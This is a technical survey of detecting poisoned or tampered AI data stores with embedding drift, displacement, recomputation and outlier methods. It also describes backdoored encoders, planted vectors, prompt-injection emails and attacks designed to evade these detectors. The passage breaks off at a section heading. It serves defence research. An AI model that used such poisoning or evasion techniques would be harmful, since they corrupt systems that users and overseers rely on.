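# Embedding drift and image-text mismatch as evidence that stored AI data has been tampered with

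## Stored AI data, embeddings and the ways they can be tampered with

Embedding drift and image-text mismatch are statistical signals that can indicate tampering with an artificial intelligence (AI) system's stored data. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding drift is any change over time in a collection's embeddings, and image-text mismatch is disagreement between an image and the text stored with it. Security researchers study both because much of an AI system's behaviour depends on stored data, so someone who alters the data can alter the behaviour without changing the system's code.

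AI data is stored in training sets, retrieval stores and agent memories. A model learns from its training set and does not consult it again, but what it learned stays in its parameters. A retrieval store is a library of documents or images that a running system searches when it receives a question. An agent memory holds notes that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, keeps from one session to the next. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia warns that a false fact planted in an agent's memory may resurface weeks later, in a conversation in which the attacker has no part. He adds that most demonstrations so far have come from security researchers.

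Every store consists of records, each containing one document, or one image with its text, along with the embeddings and metadata such as source and date. The model that computes the embeddings is called an encoder.

### Embeddings and search

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the stages of a text encoder. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words and fragments of words), computes a vector for each token using the tokens around it as context, and then merges these vectors into one, often by averaging them. The resulting vector has a fixed length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, however long the text is.

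Two embeddings are compared by the angle between them. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and gave "red cycling helmet" the vector (3, 4), "scarlet bike helmet" (4, 3) and "tax return form" (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5. The two helmets score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, while the red helmet and the tax form score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Length plays no part: (6, 8) would score exactly 1 against (3, 4).

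Cosine similarity is only a proxy for similarity of meaning, and what counts as similar depends on the encoder's training. For example, Baidya notes that a model that has learned to place paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words.

A program could find the records closest to a query by comparing the query with every stored vector. This nearest-neighbour search is exact but too slow for millions of records, so most systems use an index that examines only a promising part of the store. One common index links each vector to a few of its neighbours and follows those links, while another sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest ones. Both very probably find the true nearest neighbours but don't guarantee it. A vector database combines such an index with the records themselves. *Can You Trust the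 Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the encoder turns the query into a vector, the index returns the identifiers of the closest stored vectors, and the database fetches the corresponding records. Because the ranking depends on the vectors, a record with a wrong vector turns up in the wrong searches even if its text is sound.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search of this kind and gives the results to a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and computed an embedding for each. One encoder turned a question into a vector, the index returned the closest chunks (five or ten during training), and a second model wrote the answer from the question and the retrieved text. They ranked chunks by the product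 a · b without dividing by the lengths, a common variant that favors longer vectors. They also showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer without retraining. An attacker can exploit this property, since an altered record can affect answers the next time a search returns it.

### How CLIP compares images with text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, because an ordinary text encoder cannot process images. The two encoders' outputs share a single space, so cosine similarity can measure how closely an image matches a sentence.

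Each training batch of N image-caption pairs yields N image vectors and N text vectors. Of the N² possible combinations, N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the wrong ones, rewarding the choice of the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong combinations per batch. The procedure treats an image and caption as a real pair because they appear together, without checking whether the caption is true, so a false pair in the training set teaches the encoders a false association.

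*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP's trained encoders to score how well a caption matches an image. For a caption embedding c and an image embedding v, the score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0). The observed cosines ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a range of about 0 to 1. A raw cosine of 0.3 between a photo and its caption is therefore high. Work on poisoned training data often uses the name CLIPScore for the plain cosine similarity, which ranks pairs in the same order.

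### One record, five kinds of tampering

Suppose an online shop stores a photo of a red cycling helmet with the description "Red cycling helmet, adult medium, not for use on motorcycles". The record also holds an embedding of the photo and one of the text.

If an attacker changes the description to "electric kettle", its new embedding lies far from the old one and its similarity to the photo falls. Smaller edits are harder to detect. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions in which one noun had been replaced with a plausible but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting the word "not" from the helmet's description is even harder to detect, because the embedding may hardly move and nothing in the photo shows that the new claim is false. The embedding changes only if the shop recomputes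 it after the edit. Otherwise, the old vector stays stored with the new text.

An attacker may change the photo instead. Replacing it with a picture of a kettle would produce the same mismatch, but an attacker can also leave the helmet plainly visible and add a small visual mark, called a trigger. Attacks on training sets commonly pair the trigger with a false caption. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a picture of a deer carries a trigger and "An image of cat" replaces its caption. A CLIP model trained on such pairs can learn to place any image with the trigger near the words for cat.

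Someone with write access to the database can overwrite the embedding without changing the photo or description. A person who opens the record sees nothing wrong, but searches for helmets may miss it. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) examines the same act with a different motive, testing six techniques a thief could use to hide stolen data in the numbers of stored vectors. The image and text still match each other, but the stored vector no longer matches them. A defender can look for this mismatch by recomputing the embedding with the original encoder.

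Adding new records can do harm without changing the helmet's record, so comparing that record before and after would not reveal the attack. Li and colleagues describe earlier attacks that insert texts written to rank highly for chosen queries. Their own attack requires no knowledge of the queries. It places vectors near the centre of the stored ones, where they become hubs, which are records that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because public datasets often come with ready-made embeddings and anyone can upload a doctored copy.

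An attacker can also replace the encoder with a corrupted one. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes image encoders in which a visual trigger shifts the embedding toward a concept the attacker chose. Such an encoder can still return a normal embedding for the ordinary helmet photo, so comparing it with last month's vectors reveals little. A legitimate encoder upgrade, by contrast, may change every embedding even though no record has changed. A corrupted encoder also makes any check that relies on it unreliable, because the attacker has tampered with the model used to make the measurements.

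### Poisoning, attackers and detectors

Poisoning means adding or altering stored data so that a system that trains on it, or retrieves from it, misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the word more narrowly in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, as interference during training, and calls tampering with the model itself model poisoning. Work on retrieval stores, including that of Li and colleagues, applies the word to planted records that no model trains on, and defenders checking whether a store is sound need this wider definition. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is a learned response to a trigger the attacker chose. Tests on ordinary inputs can easily miss a backdoor because the response doesn't appear without the trigger.

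An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a trained model).

A detector gives each record a suspicion score and flags those that reach a threshold. Recall is the share of poisoned records it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unpoisoned records it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either, so an FPR is hard to interpret without the recall at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore report FPR at 100% recall, which is the FPR when the threshold is just low enough to catch every poisoned record. They also report the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned record scores above a random unpoisoned one.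 An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A ten-record example shows how FPR at 100% recall and AUROC differ. Two records are poisoned and score 0.9 and 0.5. Of the eight clean records, one scores 0.7, one 0.6 and the rest below 0.5. Catching both poisoned records requires a threshold of 0.5, which also flags two clean records, so FPR at 100% recall is 2/8, or 25%. AUROC is the share of the 16 poisoned-clean pairs in which the poisoned record scores higher. The record at 0.9 scores higher than all eight clean records and the one at 0.5 scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. In a large store, a single well-hidden poisoned record can sharply raise FPR at 100% recall while barely changing the AUROC. Neither metric accounts for how rare poisoned records are, which affects the share of alarms that are false.

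### Change, disagreement and intent

Semantic drift is a change in what records mean, or in the meaning an encoder assigns to them. Defenders measure embedding drift to detect it, but one kind of drift can occur with little or none of the other. An encoder upgrade changes every stored embedding, even though the records keep their meaning. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction reverses its meaning but may barely change its embedding.

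Neither kind of drift proves that anyone altered the data deliberately. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, treats drift in the data an AI system receives as natural and expected. The causes it lists include a switch from miles to kilometres earlier in the data pipeline and a merger that changes who uses which data.

Mismatch also has many innocent causes. When Radford and colleagues considered YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos, as training data, they found that many images had automatically generated file names as titles or camera settings as descriptions. Keeping only the images with natural English titles or descriptions left about 15 million. Careful captions can also score poorly. Hessel and colleagues found CLIPScore relatively weak on news captions, which require context that the picture alone does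 not supply.

Even an exact test of whether stored data has changed can't show whether the change was malicious. VectorPin, a signing scheme that *VectorSmuggle* proposes, reports separately whether the vector has changed, the source text has changed, the encoder differs from the one on file, or the signature is forged or comes from an unknown key. The paper notes that an ordinary data pipeline may have changed the source text.

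There are three views on how defenders should look for evidence of tampering. The first is that they should examine the content, because poisoned records tend to have embeddings that shift, fit poorly with neighbouring records or don't match their own images. The second is that they should verify provenance, using signatures and similar records to establish where each item came from and whether it has changed since. The third is that they should monitor which records searches return and how the system then behaves. The NSA guidance recommends measures of all three kinds, so the dispute is over how much to rely on each. That depends on whether a defender can tell hostile changes from ordinary ones, whether an attacker can make a poisoned record's image and text match, and how many false alarms the checks produce when almost no records have been tampered with.

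## The case for watching how embeddings change over time

An attacker who tampers with a store has to change a vector, a text, an image, the set of records or the encoder. Drift monitoring looks for such changes by comparing the store with a saved earlier state, called the baseline, so the defender doesn't need to know in advance what the attack looks like.

Most defenders would have to set up the baseline themselves. According to the vendor survey in *VectorSmuggle*, the major vector databases do not appear to have default controls for inspecting the distribution of incoming vectors, or a tamper-evident record of later changes. The baseline also has to be kept out of reach of anyone who can write to the store, since they could otherwise overwrite it along with the records.

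Even a crude baseline can help. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives an example in which a faulty pipeline refills a legal assistant's search index with outdated case law. Nobody notices because nobody has recorded index versions or refresh times, and the assistant cites superseded rulings. The paper recommends an immediate alert when a large share of the retrieved text, such as 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. Defenders can make finer comparisons with embeddings than with version numbers, and can do so for the whole store, a single record or the encoder.

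### The whole store

The simplest test averages all the vectors in each version of the store and measures the distance between the two averages:

shift = ‖ (1/n) Σ vᵢ − (1/m) Σ v′ⱼ ‖,

where v₁ … vₙ are the old vectors and v′₁ … v′ₘ the new ones. This takes one pass through the data, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that half the vectors in a large store are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), and that after an update half are (0, 1) and half are (0, −1). Every vector has changed, yet the mean is (0, 0) both times.

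Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing the vectors pair by pair. It uses a kernel, a function that gives 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), with σ set to the median distance between points in the combined data. For m old vectors x and n new vectors x′, their estimate is

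MMD² = [1/(m² − m)] Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n² − n)] Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The three terms are the average closeness within the old data, the average closeness within the new data, and twice the average closeness between old and new. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for random variation. In the example above, the median distance is √2, the average kernel value is about 0.530 within each version and 0.243 between the two, and MMD² is about 0.57.

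A permutation test shows whether an MMD² value could be due to chance. The defender pools the old and new vectors, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes MMD² and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of records, so defenders generally run the test on a sample. Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 records for this reason.

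A defender can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues split the old and new datasets in half, trained the classifier on the first halves and tested it on the second. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so accuracy significantly above 50% is evidence of drift. The classifier also ranks records by how confidently it assigns them to the new data, so an investigator can start with the highest-ranked ones. The researchers tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after their tests had found a difference between its official training and test sets. Many of the highest-ranked digits were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

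Cluster histograms are a cheaper way to localise a change. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, described a system that the monitoring company Fiddler AI had by then run for 18 months. It sorts the baseline vectors into k clusters and records the share in each. It then assigns every new vector to the nearest of the same cluster centres and compares the two lists of shares, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

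JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

The result is 0 for identical histograms and log 2 for histograms with no cluster in common. Using more clusters made the system more sensitive, but the gains leveled off between six and ten clusters.

In one deployment, the system monitored searches on an online design platform, comparing 1.3 million queries that arrived over two and a half months with a baseline of 500,000. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from one cluster containing gibberish and non-English queries, because the data pipeline began handling such queries differently that week. The system had detected a real change and identified the affected data, although the change was not an attack.

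Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software, compared several of these tests on comments, news items and food reviews, though it says the comparison isn't academic research. It simulated drift by adding more and more examples of one class, such as toxic comments, and recommended the classifier as a sensible default. It used AUROC to measure how well the classifier ranked new records above old ones, and suggested 0.55 as a possible alarm threshold. The other tests responded weakly to the food reviews because neutral and positive reviews overlapped in the embedding space, and a drift test can only measure differences that the encoder represents.

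Store-level tests are much weaker when only part of the data has changed. Rabanser and colleagues applied simulated changes to a tenth, half or all of the images in a dataset. With 1,000 images, their best method detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image, 72% of those that affected half and 54% of those that affected a tenth. With 10,000 images, it still detected only 66% of the shifts that affected a tenth. They suggested that outlier detection might work better when so few images have changed, and they did not propose their approach as a defence against worst-case attackers.

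### Ten records in a hundred thousand

Poisoning may involve far less than 10% of a store. Consider a store of 100,000 embeddings, all of length 1, in which an attacker replaces ten. A replacement moves a vector furthest when it points in exactly the opposite direction, and the distance is then 2. Even if all ten move that far and in the same direction, the mean moves by at most

10 × 2 / 100,000 = 0.0002.

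Now suppose that the store's owner updates 1,000 records in the same period, and that the old and new vectors are all at right angles to one another. Each update moves a vector by √2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of these changes has length √(1,000 × 2) ≈ 44.7, so the mean moves by 44.7 / 100,000 ≈ 0.00045. That is more than twice as far as the attack could move it. Real updates often share a subject, which makes the attack even harder to detect. If all 1,000 vectors moved by √2 in the same direction, the mean would shift by 0.014, or 70 times the attacker's maximum.

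More sophisticated store-level tests have similar limits. With the kernel above, ten replacements out of 100,000 can change the MMD (the square root of MMD²) by at most 10 × √2 / 100,000, or about 0.00014. They can change each cluster's share in a histogram by at most 0.0001. Even the best possible classifier could not exceed an AUROC of about 0.5001, because all but ten records are identical in the old and new versions. To find the ten replacements, a defender has to look at individual records.

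### One record at a time

The basic record-level measure is displacement, the cosine distance between the embeddings of a record's old and new versions:

displacement = 1 − cos(f(old), f(new)).

Here f is a frozen encoder, meaning its parameters do not change between the two measurements. With the two-number vectors from the previous section, editing "red cycling helmet" to "scarlet bike helmet" gives a displacement of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, while replacing it with "tax return form" gives a displacement of 1.

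In the store of 100,000 records, displacement is zero, apart from rounding, for the 98,990 that nobody touched. The remaining 1,010 form a list containing the ten hostile changes, which an average would have hidden, and the 1,000 honest ones. A later section takes up the harder problem of separating the two groups. A defender could produce the same list by comparing file checksums, but displacement also ranks the records for inspection, with the largest changes in meaning first. This ranking helps against an attacker who replaces a product description with an advertisement, but much less against an edit like the deleted "not" described earlier.

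Neighbour overlap measures how far a change affects searches. The defender lists the k nearest neighbours of a record before and after and computes

overlap = (number of records on both lists) / k.

If six of a helmet's ten nearest neighbours are still on the list, the overlap is 0.6. Displacement and overlap can give different results, because a small displacement can replace most of a record's neighbours where records are tightly packed, while a larger one may replace none where they are sparse. Overlap also falls without tampering when a shop adds twenty new helmets, which will push some old neighbours off the list. The defender can remove much of this effect by counting only records that were in both versions of the store.

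Neither measure covers a newly added record, because it has no earlier version. The defender needs other clean text to compare it with. A recent experiment on malicious emails shows that this can work well, but that the results depend heavily on where the reference text comes from.

### A test on clean and injected emails

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, applied displacement to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a language model inside the text it processes. They used emails from LLMail-Inject, a collection that participants in a public challenge wrote to manipulate an AI email assistant. They had GPT-3.5 write a clean version of each malicious email, meant to preserve the task and remove the attack, and also generate pairs in which both texts were clean. The drift score was the displacement between the two texts in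 a pair.

They first fine-tuned the encoders on labelled examples to treat clean–clean pairs as similar and injected–clean pairs as dissimilar. They then tested four encoders on 51,603 new pairs, half of which contained an injection. The system chose the alarm threshold by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores, one for each kind of pair. The target was to flag about half of all pairs and no more than 3% of the clean ones.

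Accuracy was high, at 95.3% to 95.6% for the three large language models used as encoders and 90.8% for the smaller Sentence-BERT. The false positive rates (FPR) are less certain. The abstract gives a rate below 3%, which matches the average of the four reported figures, but the figure for Llama 3 is 5.5%. The reported rates also don't fit the reported accuracy and recall. When half the pairs are clean, accuracy is the average of recall and (1 − FPR), so FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. The last column of this table shows the rates calculated with that formula.

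| Encoder | Accuracy | Recall | FPR reported | FPR implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.11% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.35% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.60% |

By this calculation, three of the four encoders exceeded the 3% cap. Sentence-BERT's overall recall also can't be 81.78% if, as reported, the detector flagged at least 86.2% of the emails in each of the five attack categories. These discrepancies make the exact error rates unreliable, but they don't overturn the finding that drift separated most of the pairs.

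"Zero-shot" usually describes a method that handles a task without training on examples of it. Sekar and colleagues call their method zero-shot "after the fine tuning", but they fine-tuned it on labelled injections from the same collection as the test, so it is a trained classifier. How well it performs on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data, or on documents other than emails, is an open question.

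The clean twins raise a more serious problem. GPT-3.5 made each one from the malicious email, and a defender who could reliably remove an attack from a text would already have found it. GPT-3.5 also didn't always remove the whole attack. In one published example, the malicious email claims false authority and tells the assistant to send a confirmation message, and the clean version drops the claim but still asks for the message. Each injected–clean pair also combines a challenge participant's text with GPT-3.5's rewrite, while GPT-3.5 generated the clean–clean pairs, so some of the measured drift may reflect who wrote the text.

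For a stored record, the natural clean twin is its previous version. This puts the owner of a store in a better position than the owner of an inbox, because the twin existed before the attack and isn't derived from the attacker's text. But the comparison is only as trustworthy as the baseline, and a record that was poisoned on arrival has no clean version to compare with. Sekar and colleagues did not test the method on successive versions of stored documents, where both texts in an ordinary pair would be real, and legitimate edits could be large. They also acknowledge that attackers may write injections designed to pass the embedding check.

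### Recomputing the stored vector

If an attacker has overwritten a vector and left the text alone, the defender can detect the change without an old copy of the vector. The defender runs the stored text through the original encoder and accepts the stored vector v only if

cos(v, f(text)) ≥ τ,

where τ is a tolerance slightly below 1. The check also works for new records. It requires only the text and a trusted copy of the encoder.

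A tolerance seems necessary because two computations of the same embedding seldom agree to the last digit, even without tampering. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many texts the encoder processes at once. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured differences of roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate when the encoder ran at ordinary precision. The largest angle between vectors from two types of processor was 0.04°. Running the encoder with 8-bit integers, a common way to save time and memory, caused far larger differences. For one small encoder, the median cosine with the full-precision vector was 0.956, and the cosine threshold had to be as low as 0.904, or about 25°, to accept 99.9% of untampered vectors.

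Each query has a margin, the angle by which the correct record is closer to it than any other record. If the tolerance is wider than the margin, an attacker can alter a vector so that it passes the check but puts the wrong record first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found median margins of only 2.1° to 7.4° across five collections and two encoders. The table shows the share of questions about Wikipedia passages that are at risk, counting only those for which the right passage originally came first.

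| Tolerance (cosine) | Angle | At risk, BGE-M3 encoder | At risk, MiniLM encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

These worst cases assume an attacker who targets one query at a time and knows its exact wording. At a tolerance of 0.999, an attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could affect 4.5% of queries with BGE-M3 and 2.3% with MiniLM. Displacing the right passage is not always harmful, because its replacement may be nearly identical. In an end-to-end test, the researchers planted a misleading note in the material available to a small language model. At a tolerance of 0.999, the note reached the model for 2% of questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.74. At 0.904, it reached the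 model for 94% of questions, and the share fell to 0.39. A defender should therefore set the tolerance from rounding differences measured on the machines in use, and recompute embeddings at the same precision that produced the stored vectors.

Many vector databases save space by storing each vector as a short code that only approximates it, so the check has to allow for that error as well. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated that this leaves 2% to 15% of queries at risk when the database keeps eight bits per number, 55% to 89% at four bits, and practically all of them in the most compact formats. In their solution, the defender computes the embedding from the text, compresses it in the same way as the database, and requires the stored code to be identical, except where the defender's own value is so close to a boundary that rounding could put it on either side. The defender then replaces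 the stored code with the recomputed one, so the attacker has no control over the result. This procedure accepted every honest vector in their samples on three platforms.

The check takes little computing time for a small store. Embedding 1,745 passages at full precision took 73 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and at that rate 100,000 similar passages would take about 70 minutes. The check is among the strongest in drift monitoring because an untampered vector should match its text almost exactly, whatever the text is about. However, it covers only one kind of tampering and would miss a poisoned text whose embedding was computed correctly.

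### The encoder

All these record-level checks depend on the encoder. A defender can test it with a probe set, a fixed list of texts or images whose embeddings the defender recorded while the encoder was trustworthy. Running the list through the encoder later should give the same vectors, apart from rounding. Since the inputs haven't changed, a large difference must come from a change in the encoder or in the software and hardware that run it.

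A legitimate upgrade also moves the whole probe set, and the old and new vectors may not be directly comparable. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) faced this problem with historical language in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, where they computed separate word embeddings for each decade across two centuries of text. Training can rotate each decade's vectors by an arbitrary amount relative to the others, which preserves the cosines within a decade but makes comparisons between decades meaningless.

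In the helmet example, suppose that a new encoder rotates every old vector by 90°. "Red cycling helmet" moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and "scarlet bike helmet" from (4, 3) to (−3, 4). Their similarity to each other is still 0.96, so searches with the new encoder work as before. But the red helmet's new vector is at right angles to its old one and identical to the old encoder's vector for "tax return form". Comparing vectors directly across the two encoders would therefore wrongly suggest that the text had changed from describing a helmet to describing a tax form.

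Hamilton and colleagues undid the turn with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. If W contains the old vectors as columns and W′ the new ones, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

R = arg min ‖QW − W′‖_F, over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the condition on Q makes it preserve lengths and angles. If the singular value decomposition of W′Wᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. After alignment, the cosine distance between a word's old and new vectors measures how much its use has changed. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes this as still the predominant approach to the problem.

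Tracking embeddings over time recovers real changes in meaning, such as that of "broadcast", which once referred to scattering seed. But when Hamilton and colleagues used three embedding methods to list the ten words that had apparently changed most during the twentieth century, seven of the ten changes were genuine for the best method and one was for the worst. Some of the other words, including "romance" and "special", were listed because scans of novels sometimes included covers and advertisements, so their vectors had moved because of a change in the collection of texts.

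A store's owner can use the same method after an upgrade by fitting the rotation on trusted records and then looking for records whose new embeddings are far from the positions it predicts. This works well only if the encoders differ by little more than a rotation. If the new encoder organises meanings differently, embeddings throughout the store will be far from their predicted positions. Neighbour overlap is useful in that case because it compares the lists of a record's nearest neighbours found within each version, which requires no alignment.

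### Traces of a backdoor without its trigger

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) presents evidence that some poisoned text encoders change even on ordinary inputs. A probe set might therefore reveal a backdoor without containing its trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Chen and Zhu studied models that generate images from text, where an encoder turns the user's prompt into the vectors that guide the image. In their main experiment, they used an existing attack to fine-tune the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger in the prompt would produce a style the attacker had chosen, such as black-and-white photography.

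Their framework, SEMAD, measures drift between the clean and poisoned encoders on the same prompt x:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_poisoned(x)).

They computed this score for 120 prompts related to the target style, combining 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo", and for 120 matching prompts with neutral descriptions. No prompt contained the trigger. The mean drift for related prompts was 9.43 times that for neutral ones when the target was black and white, 3.17 times when it was blur, and only 1.50 times when it was an object (a dog).

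The damage also appeared in the images. Given "a black and white photo of a cat", the poisoned model produced a colour picture. Chen and Zhu used a separate, clean CLIP model to score how well each image matched its prompt, then compared the clean and poisoned generators. For the black-and-white attack, the match worsened significantly more on related prompts than on neutral ones (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). For the dog attack, they found no significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83).

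They explain the pattern by the two aims of the attacker's training. One part of it pulls triggered prompts towards the target, and another tries to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The compromise leaves the target itself nearly still and distorts the region around it. In symbols, if Δf(x) is the change in the embedding of prompt x, then for a prompt that differs from the target x₀ by a small amount δ,

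Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ,

where the matrix J describes how quickly the change varies around the target. The first term stays small while J becomes large, so prompts close to the target can move a long way even though the target doesn't.

This would account for earlier evaluations that found little damage. The average match between images and a general set of prompts had fallen only from about 0.30 to 0.28, because few of those prompts concerned the target style. This is the same problem as with the ten records. The defender doesn't know which concept the attacker chose, so a probe set needs several closely related probes for each of many concepts. The largest movements also matter more than the average.

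Chen and Zhu looked for the same pattern in an image encoder poisoned by a different attack, which targeted the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. They aligned the clean and poisoned encoders by orthogonal Procrustes, fitting the rotation only on unrelated images so that the alignment would not hide changes caused by the attack. The embeddings of other birds had moved more than those of unrelated pictures, and slightly more than those of lorikeets.

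The method requires a clean reference encoder. If the encoder in use should be an exact copy of that reference, a defender can compare the two files and doesn't need a drift score. The score is useful when the files should differ, for example when a supplier delivers a fine-tuned version of a public encoder. The defender then needs to know how far legitimate fine-tuning would move the same concepts. Chen and Zhu included a legitimately fine-tuned encoder when they measured how well images matched prompts, but they evaluated it on general prompts, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a legitimate update focused on black-and-white photography.

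Chen and Zhu also tested an attack based on textual inversion, which trains the vector of one placeholder word and leaves the rest of the text encoder unchanged. On prompts without that word, the match between image and text hardly changed, apart from a few outliers. A defender could run thousands of ordinary probes through such an encoder and find little wrong, because none of them would contain the placeholder word.

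## The case for looking for records that sit oddly among their neighbours

Training sets collected from the web usually have no clean earlier version to compare against. The defender can instead compare the records with one another and look for embeddings in unusual positions. This approach assumes that poisoned records end up in positions where clean records are rare.

### Clusters in labelled data

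Two influential methods from 2018 apply to classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the suspect data and used the output of its last hidden layer as each input's embedding. They compressed each embedding to ten numbers and split each class into two clusters. They reasoned that the network uses different features to give poisoned and clean inputs the same label. If an attacker labels images of stop signs bearing a sticker as speed limit signs, the network learns to respond to the stop sign and sticker together, but it recognises a real speed limit sign by its own features.

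The procedure always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. To test whether a cluster was poisoned, the researchers retrained the network without it and checked whether the new network gave the removed inputs their stated label or a different one. When 10% of the MNIST digits were poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from honest images with almost 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned.

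Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, computed an outlier score instead. For each class, they subtracted the mean embedding μ from every embedding rᵢ and found the direction v in which the results varied most. The score is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)².

A compact group of poisoned inputs stretches the class in one direction, so the direction of greatest variation tends to follow the line between the poisoned inputs and the clean ones. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos with 5,000 per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on roughly 90% of triggered test images. After the images that scored highest along this direction were removed and the network was retrained, its error rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

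Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the clean and poisoned records in a class are far enough apart. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the guarantee requires the squared distance between the group means to be at least 6σ²/ε. The means must therefore be about 11σ apart for ε = 5%, but about 245σ apart for ε = 0.01%. The method can work at smaller distances, but this condition suggests why it struggles when poisoning is rare.

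Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their method, though they called for further work. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon provided evidence against relying on separation between poisoned and clean images. In its test, spectral signatures could flag 135 images in a class known to contain 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes tested, they found none of the poisoned images, probably because the attack had left little distance between the two groups.

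Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that many earlier attacks left poisoned and clean data in separate clusters, then designed attacks that avoided this. The new attacks discouraged the network from relying on the trigger alone and made the poisoned images less similar to one another. They got past existing defences based on separation and still worked reliably, even though the attacker controlled only a small part of the data and none of the training.

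### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

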